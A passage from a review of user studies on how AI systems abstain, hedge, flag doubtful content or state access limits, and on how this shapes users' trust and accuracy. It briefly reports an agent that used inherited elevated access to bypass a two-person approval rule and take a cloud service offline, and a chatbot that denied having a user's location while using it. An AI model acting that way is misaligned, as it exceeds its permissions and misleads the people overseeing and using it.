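Ratings also varied with participants' need for cognitive closure, which is a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured this trait with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People one standard deviation above the average rated the AI that never abstained 3.64 overall, compared with 3.23 for the versions that abstained. People one standard deviation below the average rated the versions that abstained higher, at 3.30 compared with 3.06, but that difference was not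 significant.

Participants were about 1.9 points less satisfied with abstentions than with definite answers, whatever their need for closure. But those with a high need for closure rated correct answers only 0.72 points higher for accuracy than hallucinations, compared with 0.93 points among those with a low need. So the users who most favour an agent that always answers are somewhat worse at noticing when its answers are false.

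An earlier study, *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), found that withholding predictions did not lower users' opinion of a system. The study showed 108 British adults short phrases that people had written when describing either a laptop or a jacket they wanted. Participants decided which product each phrase described, helped by software that suggested an answer. Most phrases were clear, but ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". For those ten, one version of the software always suggested the correct answer, one suggested nothing and one always suggested the wrong answer. Participants rated the software on seven-point scales.

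| Software's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Users' accuracy on those phrases | Perceived performance | Perceived competence | Perceived trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| No suggestion | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

None of the differences in ratings was significant. Papenmeier and colleagues take this as a sign that software can abstain without losing credibility. But the ratings were no lower for software that was wrong about every ambiguous phrase, so they may have been insensitive to what the software did. Participants never learned the right answers, and each group had only about 36 people. The researchers had also told users of the abstaining version beforehand that the software could not reach a decision on some phrases, which may have made the missing decisions less disappointing.

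The differences in users' accuracy were much clearer. Compared with no suggestion, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, while correct ones raised it by only seven, a gain that was not statistically significant. These figures give a rough idea of when software should abstain. If its suggestions on ambiguous phrases are right with probability *p*, they help users only when:

76*p* + 42(1 − *p*) > 69

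This requires *p* to be above about 79%, so software that is correct 70% of the time on such phrases would leave users worse off than if it made no suggestions. The estimate assumes that people would treat a mix of correct and wrong suggestions the same way they treated suggestions that were all correct or all wrong.

Many users were unaware of the harm. Of those who received wrong suggestions, 56% reported that the suggestions had not influenced them.

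### Whether abstaining makes other answers more credible

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that users consider an agent's answers more reliable when it sometimes abstains. Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.98 when the AI never abstained and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes did. They rated hallucinations at 3.06 when it never abstained and between 3.05 and 3.16 when it sometimes did. None of these differences was significant. They also thought the AI was about equally confident in its definite answers whether or not it sometimes abstained.

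In this experiment, however, the AI that sometimes said "I don't know" was no more reliable when it did answer than the one that always answered, because half of the definite answers were false in every group. Participants had enough general knowledge to suspect many of the false answers, and an AI that declines one question but confidently gets the next one wrong doesn't seem careful.

The random order of the replies would also have weakened any effect, because participants rated some answers before they knew that the AI ever abstained. With two abstentions among 18 replies, on average a third of the definite answers would come before the first abstention, and with four, a fifth would. A better test would use an agent that actually abstains when it is likely to be wrong, and would let users see enough of its record to notice.

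Abstentions may affect whether users follow an agent's advice, even if their opinion of its answers doesn't change. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to get. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and replaced its advice on two of the middle four decisions, picked at random, with the words "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the advice always pointed to a good option.

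The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. The 115 participants who rated their own financial skills most highly switched to the AI's recommendation on 53.3% of the last two decisions when it sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% when it gave advice every time. Among the other 340, the rate was 68.1% with abstentions and 73.4% without, a difference that was not significant. Because the second group was about three times as large, the two changes almost cancel out across all participants.

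Wolczynski and colleagues compared decisions on which self-rated experts had first chosen a poor option. Experts who received AI advice every time accepted it in 57% of these cases at first but only 41% later, whereas those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 61% to 67%. The abstentions seem to have stopped the experts from losing patience with the AI. They don't seem to have convinced the experts that its remaining advice was better, since the experts did not become significantly more confident in its recommendations when it sometimes abstained.

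Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who trust their own judgment find it tiring to keep weighing it against the AI's, and that abstentions give them a rest. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

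"No advice available" also differs from "I don't know." The instructions described the AI's silence as a deliberate policy that would support good decisions, and users may be less forgiving when an AI is silent because it doesn't know the answer.

### What users lose when an agent always answers

People working without AI often admit to themselves that they don't know something, and an agent that always answers can discourage this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could consult an AI model, which the researchers chose partly because it almost always got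 these questions wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, which used AI answers recorded in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know." In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

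| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

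People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's false answers replaced both "I don't know" responses and correct answers that people would have given on their own. Participants didn't notice that they were doing worse. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, their average confidence in their answers was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not. Even so, participants with AI declined far fewer questions than those without it. Answering earned money on average only if a participant was more than 50% likely to be right. The percentages in the table imply that people without AI lost an average of about three cents over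 the six questions, while those with AI lost about 36 cents.

The stakes were small, and people might be more cautious with a diagnosis or a contract. Marcoccia and colleagues also compared an AI that always answers only with no AI at all, so their experiments can't show whether an agent that says "I don't know" would prompt users to admit their own ignorance. Users might instead guess, or ask other agents until one answers.

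The AI's errors were also part of the study's design. Relying on an agent instead of writing "I don't know" is sensible if the agent is usually right, and the researchers found that newer models often answered most of these film questions correctly. But every newer model they tried failed the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. As agents improve, users have less reason to doubt any particular answer, so it is harder for them to spot the questions the agent should have declined to answer.

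## Giving an answer with stated doubt

A hedged answer, unlike an abstention, gives the user something to act on, along with a reason for caution. That caution helps when the answer is wrong but can do harm when it is right, so researchers need to measure the effect of hedging separately for each case.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

The most detailed test is an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical answers. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory, and let them use any source, including web search. One group of 114 worked without AI. The others also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

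The three groups with AI saw the same information and differed only in how some answers began. For 104 people, every answer opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For 92 people, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For another 94, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers hedged right and wrong answers alike, so people could not use a hedge to tell whether an answer was right.

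| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Confidence in own final answers (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | n/a |
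| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and confidence in its answers, and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Neither kind changed the average time per question.

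Participants treated hedged answers differently from unhedged ones in the same session. In the first-person group, they said they based their final answer on the AI's answer 57% of the time when it was hedged and 73% when it was not. They said they did their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, they spent 2.23 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.84 minutes on the rest.

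Participants without AI were both the most accurate and the fastest. The AI was wrong half the time, and 93% of the group without it searched the web instead, which helps explain the result. Participants with access to unhedged AI answers were 10.3 points less accurate than those without AI, and first-person hedges reduced that gap by 8.9 points.

First-person hedges significantly lowered participants' wish to use the AI system, from 3.25 to 2.91, and one participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". Participants' belief that the system was trustworthy hardly changed.

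### Gains on wrong answers and costs on right ones

Kim and colleagues also analyzed participants' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI answers. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

| Group | Correct final answers when the AI was right | Correct final answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| No hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
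| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges cut over-reliance, or how often participants followed the AI when it was wrong, from 67% to 52%. Each question had only two possible answers, so any wrong answer a participant gave after seeing a wrong AI answer matched the AI's. Under-reliance didn't rise, since participants were about as accurate with hedges as without them when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw hedges still did much worse than people who hadn't seen its answers.

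Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the same group does show a drawback to hedging when the AI was right. With first-person wording, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by three or four points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points, from 43.6% to 52.0%, when the AI was wrong. Both effects were larger with impersonal wording. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and rose from 32.8% to 48.0% when it was wrong.

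These figures allow a rough estimate of when a hedge is worth adding. If *w* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, an impersonal hedge improves users' accuracy when:

15.2*w* > 11.7(1 − *w*)

Hedging makes users more accurate on average only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong, or about 30% for first-person hedges. In the experiment, half of the hedged answers were wrong, so both kinds of hedge helped slightly on average. An agent that is right 90% of the time and hedges every answer would make its users less accurate, at least until they learned to ignore the hedges. But this estimate counts all errors equally. If believing a false medical answer is far worse than doubting a true one, hedging is worthwhile at a lower error rate.

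An agent that hedged mostly on its wrong answers would do better than the one in the experiment, which hedged at random. Current models probably cannot do this reliably. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong et al., 2025) raises serious concerns about how well hedges reflect a model's uncertainty.

Hedging some answers may also affect how people treat the others. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group got 43.6% of questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Seeing first-person hedges may have made people warier of the system in general. The impersonal group got 32.8% right, about the same as the group that saw no hedges. Each group had about 100 people and the margins of error are wide, so chance could explain the difference.

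### Doubt in the first person

Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest why first-person wording made the system less appealing. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it found conflicting information. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed limitations of the system itself, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting or unreliable sources, or the difficulty of the question (51.5%, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group).

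Gaertig and Simmons found that people thought less of human advisers who said they were unsure of themselves, but not of those who described an outcome as uncertain. Similarly, when an AI system says "It's not clear" instead of "I'm not sure", it attributes the doubt to the evidence, so users have less reason to think poorly of the system.

A few participants suspected that the system's expressions of doubt were meant to avoid liability, protect its credibility or make it seem more human. Someone who sees stated doubt as legal protection has no particular reason to check the answer.

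Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence is mixed. In a direct comparison, the two hedged groups differed significantly only in their wish to use the system. On individual answers, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%. Designers who want to prompt users to check answers without putting them off might therefore prefer impersonal wording, although its benefit for overall accuracy is unproven.

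Three graduate students at Aalborg University in Denmark varied the same features in a chatbot that people could question themselves. Twenty-four participants used it to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about music, health, geography and physics, as Witten (2025) describes in *How the chatbot earns your Trust*. The chatbot answered in four styles, with openings such as "I'm sure that", "I think maybe", "The system has found that" and "The system may have found that". Participants could also see Google's top search result.

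Participants rated the chatbot as more competent when it sounded confident. Both confident styles averaged 3.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.75 for "I think maybe". Participants were also more likely to choose Google over the chatbot as their main source when the chatbot said "I think maybe" than when it said "The system has found that". Many used Google to check the chatbot and often trusted Google more, even when both gave the same answer.

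The effect on perceived integrity was different. When the chatbot expressed doubt, participants rated its integrity higher if it used the first person (3.52 for "I think maybe") than if it called itself "the system" (3.03 for "The system may have found that"). Integrity ratings did not differ significantly between confident and doubtful answers that referred to the chatbot in the same way, so they don't show that doubt itself made it seem more honest. In interviews, however, one participant recalled, "It felt honest when it said 'I'm not sure'". Another participant lost trust at once when the chatbot was too assertive.

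The Aalborg study had 24 participants, so its results are only suggestive. Each participant used all four styles, which may have made the differences between the styles more noticeable than they would be in ordinary use. Still, the results may explain why first-person hedges barely changed trusting beliefs in the medical experiment. The scale for those beliefs combined ability, benevolence and integrity, so if hedges made the system seem less able but more honest, the two changes could have cancelled out in the average.

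### What the model knows and what users think it knows

The medical experiment used random hedges, so it could not show how well people would do with informative ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined hedges that follow the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. Researchers can read out this number and compare it with how often the model is right, but users ordinarily see only the words.

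The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 had answered, and others saw trivia questions that a version of GPT-4o had answered. All participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right.

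In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. Participants consistently overestimated how accurate the answers were and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% of the time for GPT-4o. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

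To measure how far estimates were from reality, Steyvers and colleagues used expected calibration error. They sorted answers into bands by the confidence that people had in them, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If people are on average 90% confident in a band of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that band is 30 points. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model than those who did not. The overall error was about 29 points for both groups.

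In the second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers instructed the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each step down in stated confidence clearly lowered participants' estimates for all three models, so people evidently understood the phrases.

Participants were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the degree of confidence, in about nine words. The effect of length could be a problem for agents that write long reports on their work, because the detail may restore some of the confidence that a hedge takes away.

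The instruction to sound unsure also changed the content of some explanations. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A designer who simply tells a model to hedge may therefore also get invented reasons for doubt.

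Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They set two thresholds, so that "not sure" went with low confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium and "sure" with high. They then kept only the judgments from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match, rather than running a new experiment. In these judgments, participants' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

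But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one.

In the medical experiment, by contrast, hedges improved accuracy even though they were random. This is probably because participants could search the web, whereas those in the multiple-choice study had only their own knowledge and the model's reply. Stated doubt improves decisions when the user has another way to find the answer. "I'm not sure, but around $412,000" is more useful to a manager who can phone the branches than to one whose report is due in ten minutes.

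### How much doubt to express

How much doubt an AI expresses may matter as much as whether it expresses any. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee tested different levels of doubt with 156 people playing Codenames, a game in which players work out which words on a board a clue refers to. A simulated language model helped them, using phrases that ranged from "I'm sure that" to more doubtful ones. Medium uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty.

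Users liked medium uncertainty best whether the model was accurate or not. A well-calibrated model would express more doubt if it were less accurate, but a designer who followed users' preferences would give accurate and inaccurate models the same moderate tone. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced wording but put accuracy first, particularly for hard tasks or weak models.

Codenames may have favoured moderate doubt because a clue often fits several words, so a helper who is certain can seem careless. An agent that said "it could be" about a plain fact would probably do worse, since even the reflective thinkers in Palmeira and Heath's research stopped favouring moderate confidence when the situation was highly certain.

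At the other extreme, users may not notice mild doubt. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Eight replies were meant to sound confident and seven tentative. Participants rated on seven-point scales how confident the chatbot sounded and whether they would follow its advice. Averaging the published ratings by type of reply gives these results.

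| Type of reply | Number of replies | How confident it sounded | Willingness to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Tentative replies sounded as confident to participants as the others did. The accuracy of the advice had a much larger effect on how confident the chatbot sounded, so participants may have judged its confidence partly by whether its advice seemed sensible.

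These results appear to contradict those of Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants responded strongly to stated doubt, but the two studies used quite different hedges. A reply that Denecke and Gabarron classed as tentative said of a headache with visual disturbance, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." Here "probably" does little to offset the reassurance in "just". The doubt is much harder to miss in Steyvers and colleagues' "I am not sure that the answer is A". Denecke and Gabarron used an AI tool to write the replies and did not check whether readers could notice the difference in tone.

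Participants were more willing to follow the inaccurate tentative replies than the inaccurate confident ones, which is concerning because softer wording might make bad advice more persuasive. But the replies gave different advice about different symptoms. One of the confident ones told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", and participants could have rejected that advice for its content alone.

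Seven of the 15 replies also carried a disclaimer, such as a statement that the advice was no substitute for a professional medical opinion. The share of participants who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across these seven replies, and reached about 88% for replies without a disclaimer. The 89% was for advice to ignore heartburn, which had a disclaimer but was also plainly bad. The study cannot isolate the effect of disclaimers because their wording varied and the researchers did not assign them at random, but it gives no sign that they reliably lead people to seek a second opinion.

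Denecke and Gabarron suggest signalling uncertainty more clearly, for example with probability ranges, and giving warnings specific to the symptom. Their participants reacted to imagined situations, so the study doesn't show how people with real chest pain would respond.

### Highlighting, removing or blurring doubtful content

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't tell the reader which parts are doubtful. An agent could instead mark the doubtful parts, or leave them out. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested these options on 148 employees of their own company, IBM, in 22 countries. Participants imagined they were journalists and read four short biographies by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the individual facts were wrong on average.

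Each biography had five versions. One was unmarked, one highlighted the doubtful content in orange, and one highlighted the sound content in blue. Another replaced the doubtful content with "[..]". The last made the doubtful content vaguer, so that a man who "moved to Paris in 1950" might instead have moved "to another country in the 1950s". Each participant saw only one kind of version.

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check. At the end, they rated the AI.

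| Version | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Wish to use the AI (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 2.26 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful content highlighted | 3.23 | 2.46 | 66% | 37% |
| Sound content highlighted | 3.31 | 2.48 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful content removed | 3.87 | 2.83 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful content made vague | 3.87 | 2.90 | 90% | 56% |

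Participants trusted the AI significantly more when it removed or blurred doubtful content than in the other versions. Those who saw the content removed or blurred also judged significantly more statements correctly than those who saw it highlighted. The versions did not differ significantly in how much participants wanted to use the AI or in whether they opened the Wikipedia page.

Highlighting the doubtful content did not increase people's trust compared with leaving the text unmarked. It also didn't make them check more. If anything, they opened the Wikipedia page less often. Some may have taken the highlights as a substitute for checking. In an earlier study that Do and Geyer cite, users were confused about why an AI would point out its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

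Human fact-checkers identified the errors, so the content the researchers removed or blurred was false. Those versions were much more accurate than the others, and participants noticed, rating their correctness at about 3.8 out of five compared with 3.15 for the unmarked text. The additional trust was therefore justified, and it does not show that users prefer an AI that hides its failings.

Removing errors also made the judgment task easier. Some of the statements participants had to judge were false claims from the original biographies. People who read the unmarked version had already seen the AI assert those claims, but the shortened version left them out.

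Participants trusted the version that marked missing details with "[..]" exactly as much as the vague version, which gave no sign that anything was missing. Admitting the gaps therefore did not visibly reduce trust. Participants rated the shortened text lowest for completeness, at 3.07 compared with 3.45 for the unmarked text, but this difference was not significant. They knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they could not tell whether the missing details were important.

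### Trust ratings as a goal

Developers who compared these designs by trust ratings alone would sometimes choose the one that serves users worse. In the medical experiment, users who saw first-person hedges were the most accurate of any group with AI, but they were also the least inclined to use the system. In the Codenames study, users trusted the model most when it expressed moderate doubt, even when its accuracy warranted more or less. Trust and accuracy both rose when Do and Geyer removed errors from the biographies, but this required knowing exactly where the errors were.

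Software that detects errors is less reliable than human fact-checkers. Suppose a biography contains 34 claims, of which 15 are wrong, and the software flags 12 of the wrong claims and two of the 19 right ones. If the agent removes everything flagged, the reader loses two right claims and gets 17 right and three wrong. This is much better than the original, but the three remaining errors are unmarked. If the agent highlights the flagged claims instead, the same three errors are unmarked, but the reader can see from the 14 highlights that the text as a whole is unreliable. Readers would probably trust the shortened version more, and might be right to. The highlighted version could still be more useful to a reader who intends to check every claim anyway.

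Blurring is riskier when the user needs the missing detail. The sales agent could avoid a false total by replying, "Sales last month were more than $400,000." This is true and sounds competent, but it hides the fact that the west branch is missing, so the manager has no reason to phone for the figure. Do and Geyer warn that their findings do not extend to flawed or biased systems, or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

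The manager might rate the agent highly right after that reply, so a better test would also check whether the finished report contained the right total.

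## Saying what the agent cannot access or do

An agent that hedges warns the user that its answer may be wrong, but often gives no reason. The sales agent gives a reason when it reports that it couldn't open the west branch's file, and it may still be certain about the other three branches.

### How access limits differ from ignorance

The manager can check the agent's statement by trying to open the file. If the file is damaged, the agent was right, but if it opens normally, the agent probably lacks permission or the right software. "I don't know" is harder to check, because a user can't look inside a language model to see what it knows. Users can therefore catch a false statement about access more easily. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, in which Snapchat's My AI chatbot denied having a user's location and then named the nearest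 McDonald's.

An access limit also usually has a cause outside the agent. If a file server rejects the agent's password, the user has no reason to doubt the agent's arithmetic, whereas an admission of ignorance is direct evidence that the agent knows less than the user hoped. But an access limit can still make an agent look badly made, for example if it can't open an ordinary spreadsheet.

Finally, the user can often remove an access limit. Sharing a password or connecting a tool may solve the problem in a minute, but it can also give the agent more power than the task needs. Wang and colleagues studied 695 publicly reported incidents in which agents failed the people who used or encountered them. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland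 China offline for about 13 hours. The manager would be wiser to send the agent one file than to give it access to the west branch's whole server.

Some users may be reassured when an agent says, "I can't see your bank statements." In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, 14 of 20 students named the privacy of their files or accounts as a concern before they tried a general-purpose agent, and 15 named security and unintended actions.

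### Whether people blame the agent less

If people blame an agent less for problems it did not cause, they should forgive it more readily for failing to open a locked file than for not knowing something. Some findings on other kinds of limitation statement support this. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to blame the system's own limitations when it said "It's not clear" than when it said "I'm not sure". Nahar and colleagues found that people disliked an occasional abstention less when the AI said it had found too little information or conflicting information. "The server refused to open the file" also attributes the problem to something outside the agent, and it is more specific than either of those reasons.

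Admitting these limits may not always increase trust, however. A manager with a report due in ten minutes may care only that the total is missing. A manager who forgot to attach the file may resent the reminder. "I don't have access to that" can also sound like an excuse, especially if the agent uses the same words when a rule forbids it to answer.

A direct test would give people an agent that uses tools, lock one of its files, and compare how much people trust the agent when it reports the locked file, says only "I don't know", or answers confidently. Most evidence on stated limits is less direct. Researchers have varied how they describe an assistant beforehand, which examples of its work people see, or what notice comes with it, and most of these assistants did not use tools. The results show how people respond to learning that an AI system has limits, but not whether an access limit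 reduces trust less than a knowledge limit does.

### Lowering expectations before use

Preparing users for a limit can soften their disappointment. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested this before modern chatbots existed, in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. In their study, 140 Americans planned a trip with what seemed to be a travel chatbot, but trained customer-support workers typed the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the chatbot to each participant. Four groups read descriptions that compared it to a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, implying low competence, or to a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive, implying high competence. A fifth group read no comparison.

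In a separate study, 80 other people each read one of the four descriptions and, without using the chatbot, rated their interest in trying it. All ratings below are on five-point scales.

| Measure | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease and usefulness, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease and usefulness, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
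| Interest in trying it (separate study) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who expected little of the chatbot were more willing to keep using it, although everyone received human-quality help. Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. But the descriptions that made users more satisfied would have put most people off trying the chatbot.

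The benefit also seems to require very low expectations. In another experiment, with about 20 people per description, participants' intention to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 when the researchers compared the chatbot to a toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for a trained professional. The average for the toddler description was significantly higher than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another.

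Calling a capable adviser a toddler understates what it can do, so it is not an honest statement of limits. The users were pleased because the description was wrong. An accurate statement should prevent disappointment, but it is unlikely to pleasantly surprise users. Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that designers could advertise an agent as competent and then have it explain at the start of a conversation that it is still learning.

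Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, gave people accurate information instead. Their scheduling assistant highlighted sentences in emails that it classified as meeting requests. Early tests showed that people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers made it right only 50% of the time to ensure that it fell short of expectations. They tried three ways of preparing users: a gauge showing the 50% accuracy, examples explaining how the assistant recognised requests, and a slider for making it detect more or fewer requests.

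The gauge only partly corrected people's expectations. In a first study, with 116 people in the analysis, those who saw the gauge expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% among those who did not. The people who saw it had just read the true figure, yet still overestimated the assistant by about 18 points. They had also tried a short demonstration, which may have impressed them more than the number did.

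In a second study, people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. Both versions were wrong about ten emails: one missed eight meeting requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two and raised eight. The table compares ratings on seven-point scales from people who saw one of the three kinds of preparation with ratings from people who saw none.

| Measure | Version that missed more requests | Version with more false alarms |
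|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, no preparation | 4.56 | 6.02 |
| Acceptance, with preparation | 5.23 | 5.57 |
| Satisfaction, no preparation | 3.86 | 5.85 |
| Satisfaction, with preparation | 4.43 | 5.52 |

Preparing users raised acceptance and satisfaction for the version that missed more meeting requests, but the differences were not significant for the version with more false alarms. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that users can ignore a false alarm, but after a missed request they have to spot the meeting themselves and enter it by hand. People thought the version with more false alarms was right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the other, so only the version that missed more requests had disappointed them much. An unreadable file also leaves the user with extra work, so a warning in advance might help there too.

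It's less clear that stating the limit caused the improvement. Of the three kinds of preparation, only the slider had a significant effect on its own in the version that missed more requests. The effect of the accuracy gauge fell just short of significance, and the examples had no significant effect. The groups were small, with 23 people given no preparation and 16 to 24 given each kind. Preparation made people like the assistant better but did not significantly change how accurately or quickly they handled their emails.

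Telling people what an assistant can do may affect their opinion of it less than designers hope. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a page with a built-in AI assistant. For some, the assistant only summarised the post. For others, it also labelled the topic and checked facts. Participants noticed that the second assistant could do more, but did not reliably rate it as more intelligent, able, honest or well-meaning. This suggests that an agent might describe a narrow role without losing much trust, although participants who saw only the summary function were not told what the assistant couldn't do. A developer would need to test an explicit statement such as "I can't check facts".

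### Showing people how a model fails

Demonstrating a limit can make it much more vivid than describing it in general terms. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a demonstration with 418 people from a sample chosen to represent the British population. Participants evaluated an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles and other marks. For each of 15 photographs, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and estimated how accurate it was. The 10% who made the best estimates could earn a bonus.

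Before the task, the researchers divided participants into five groups. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw two confident ones, the third two unconfident ones, and the fourth one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

The averages below combine ratings of trust and trustworthiness over the 15 predictions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

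| What participants saw beforehand | Average trust in the predictions |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71 |
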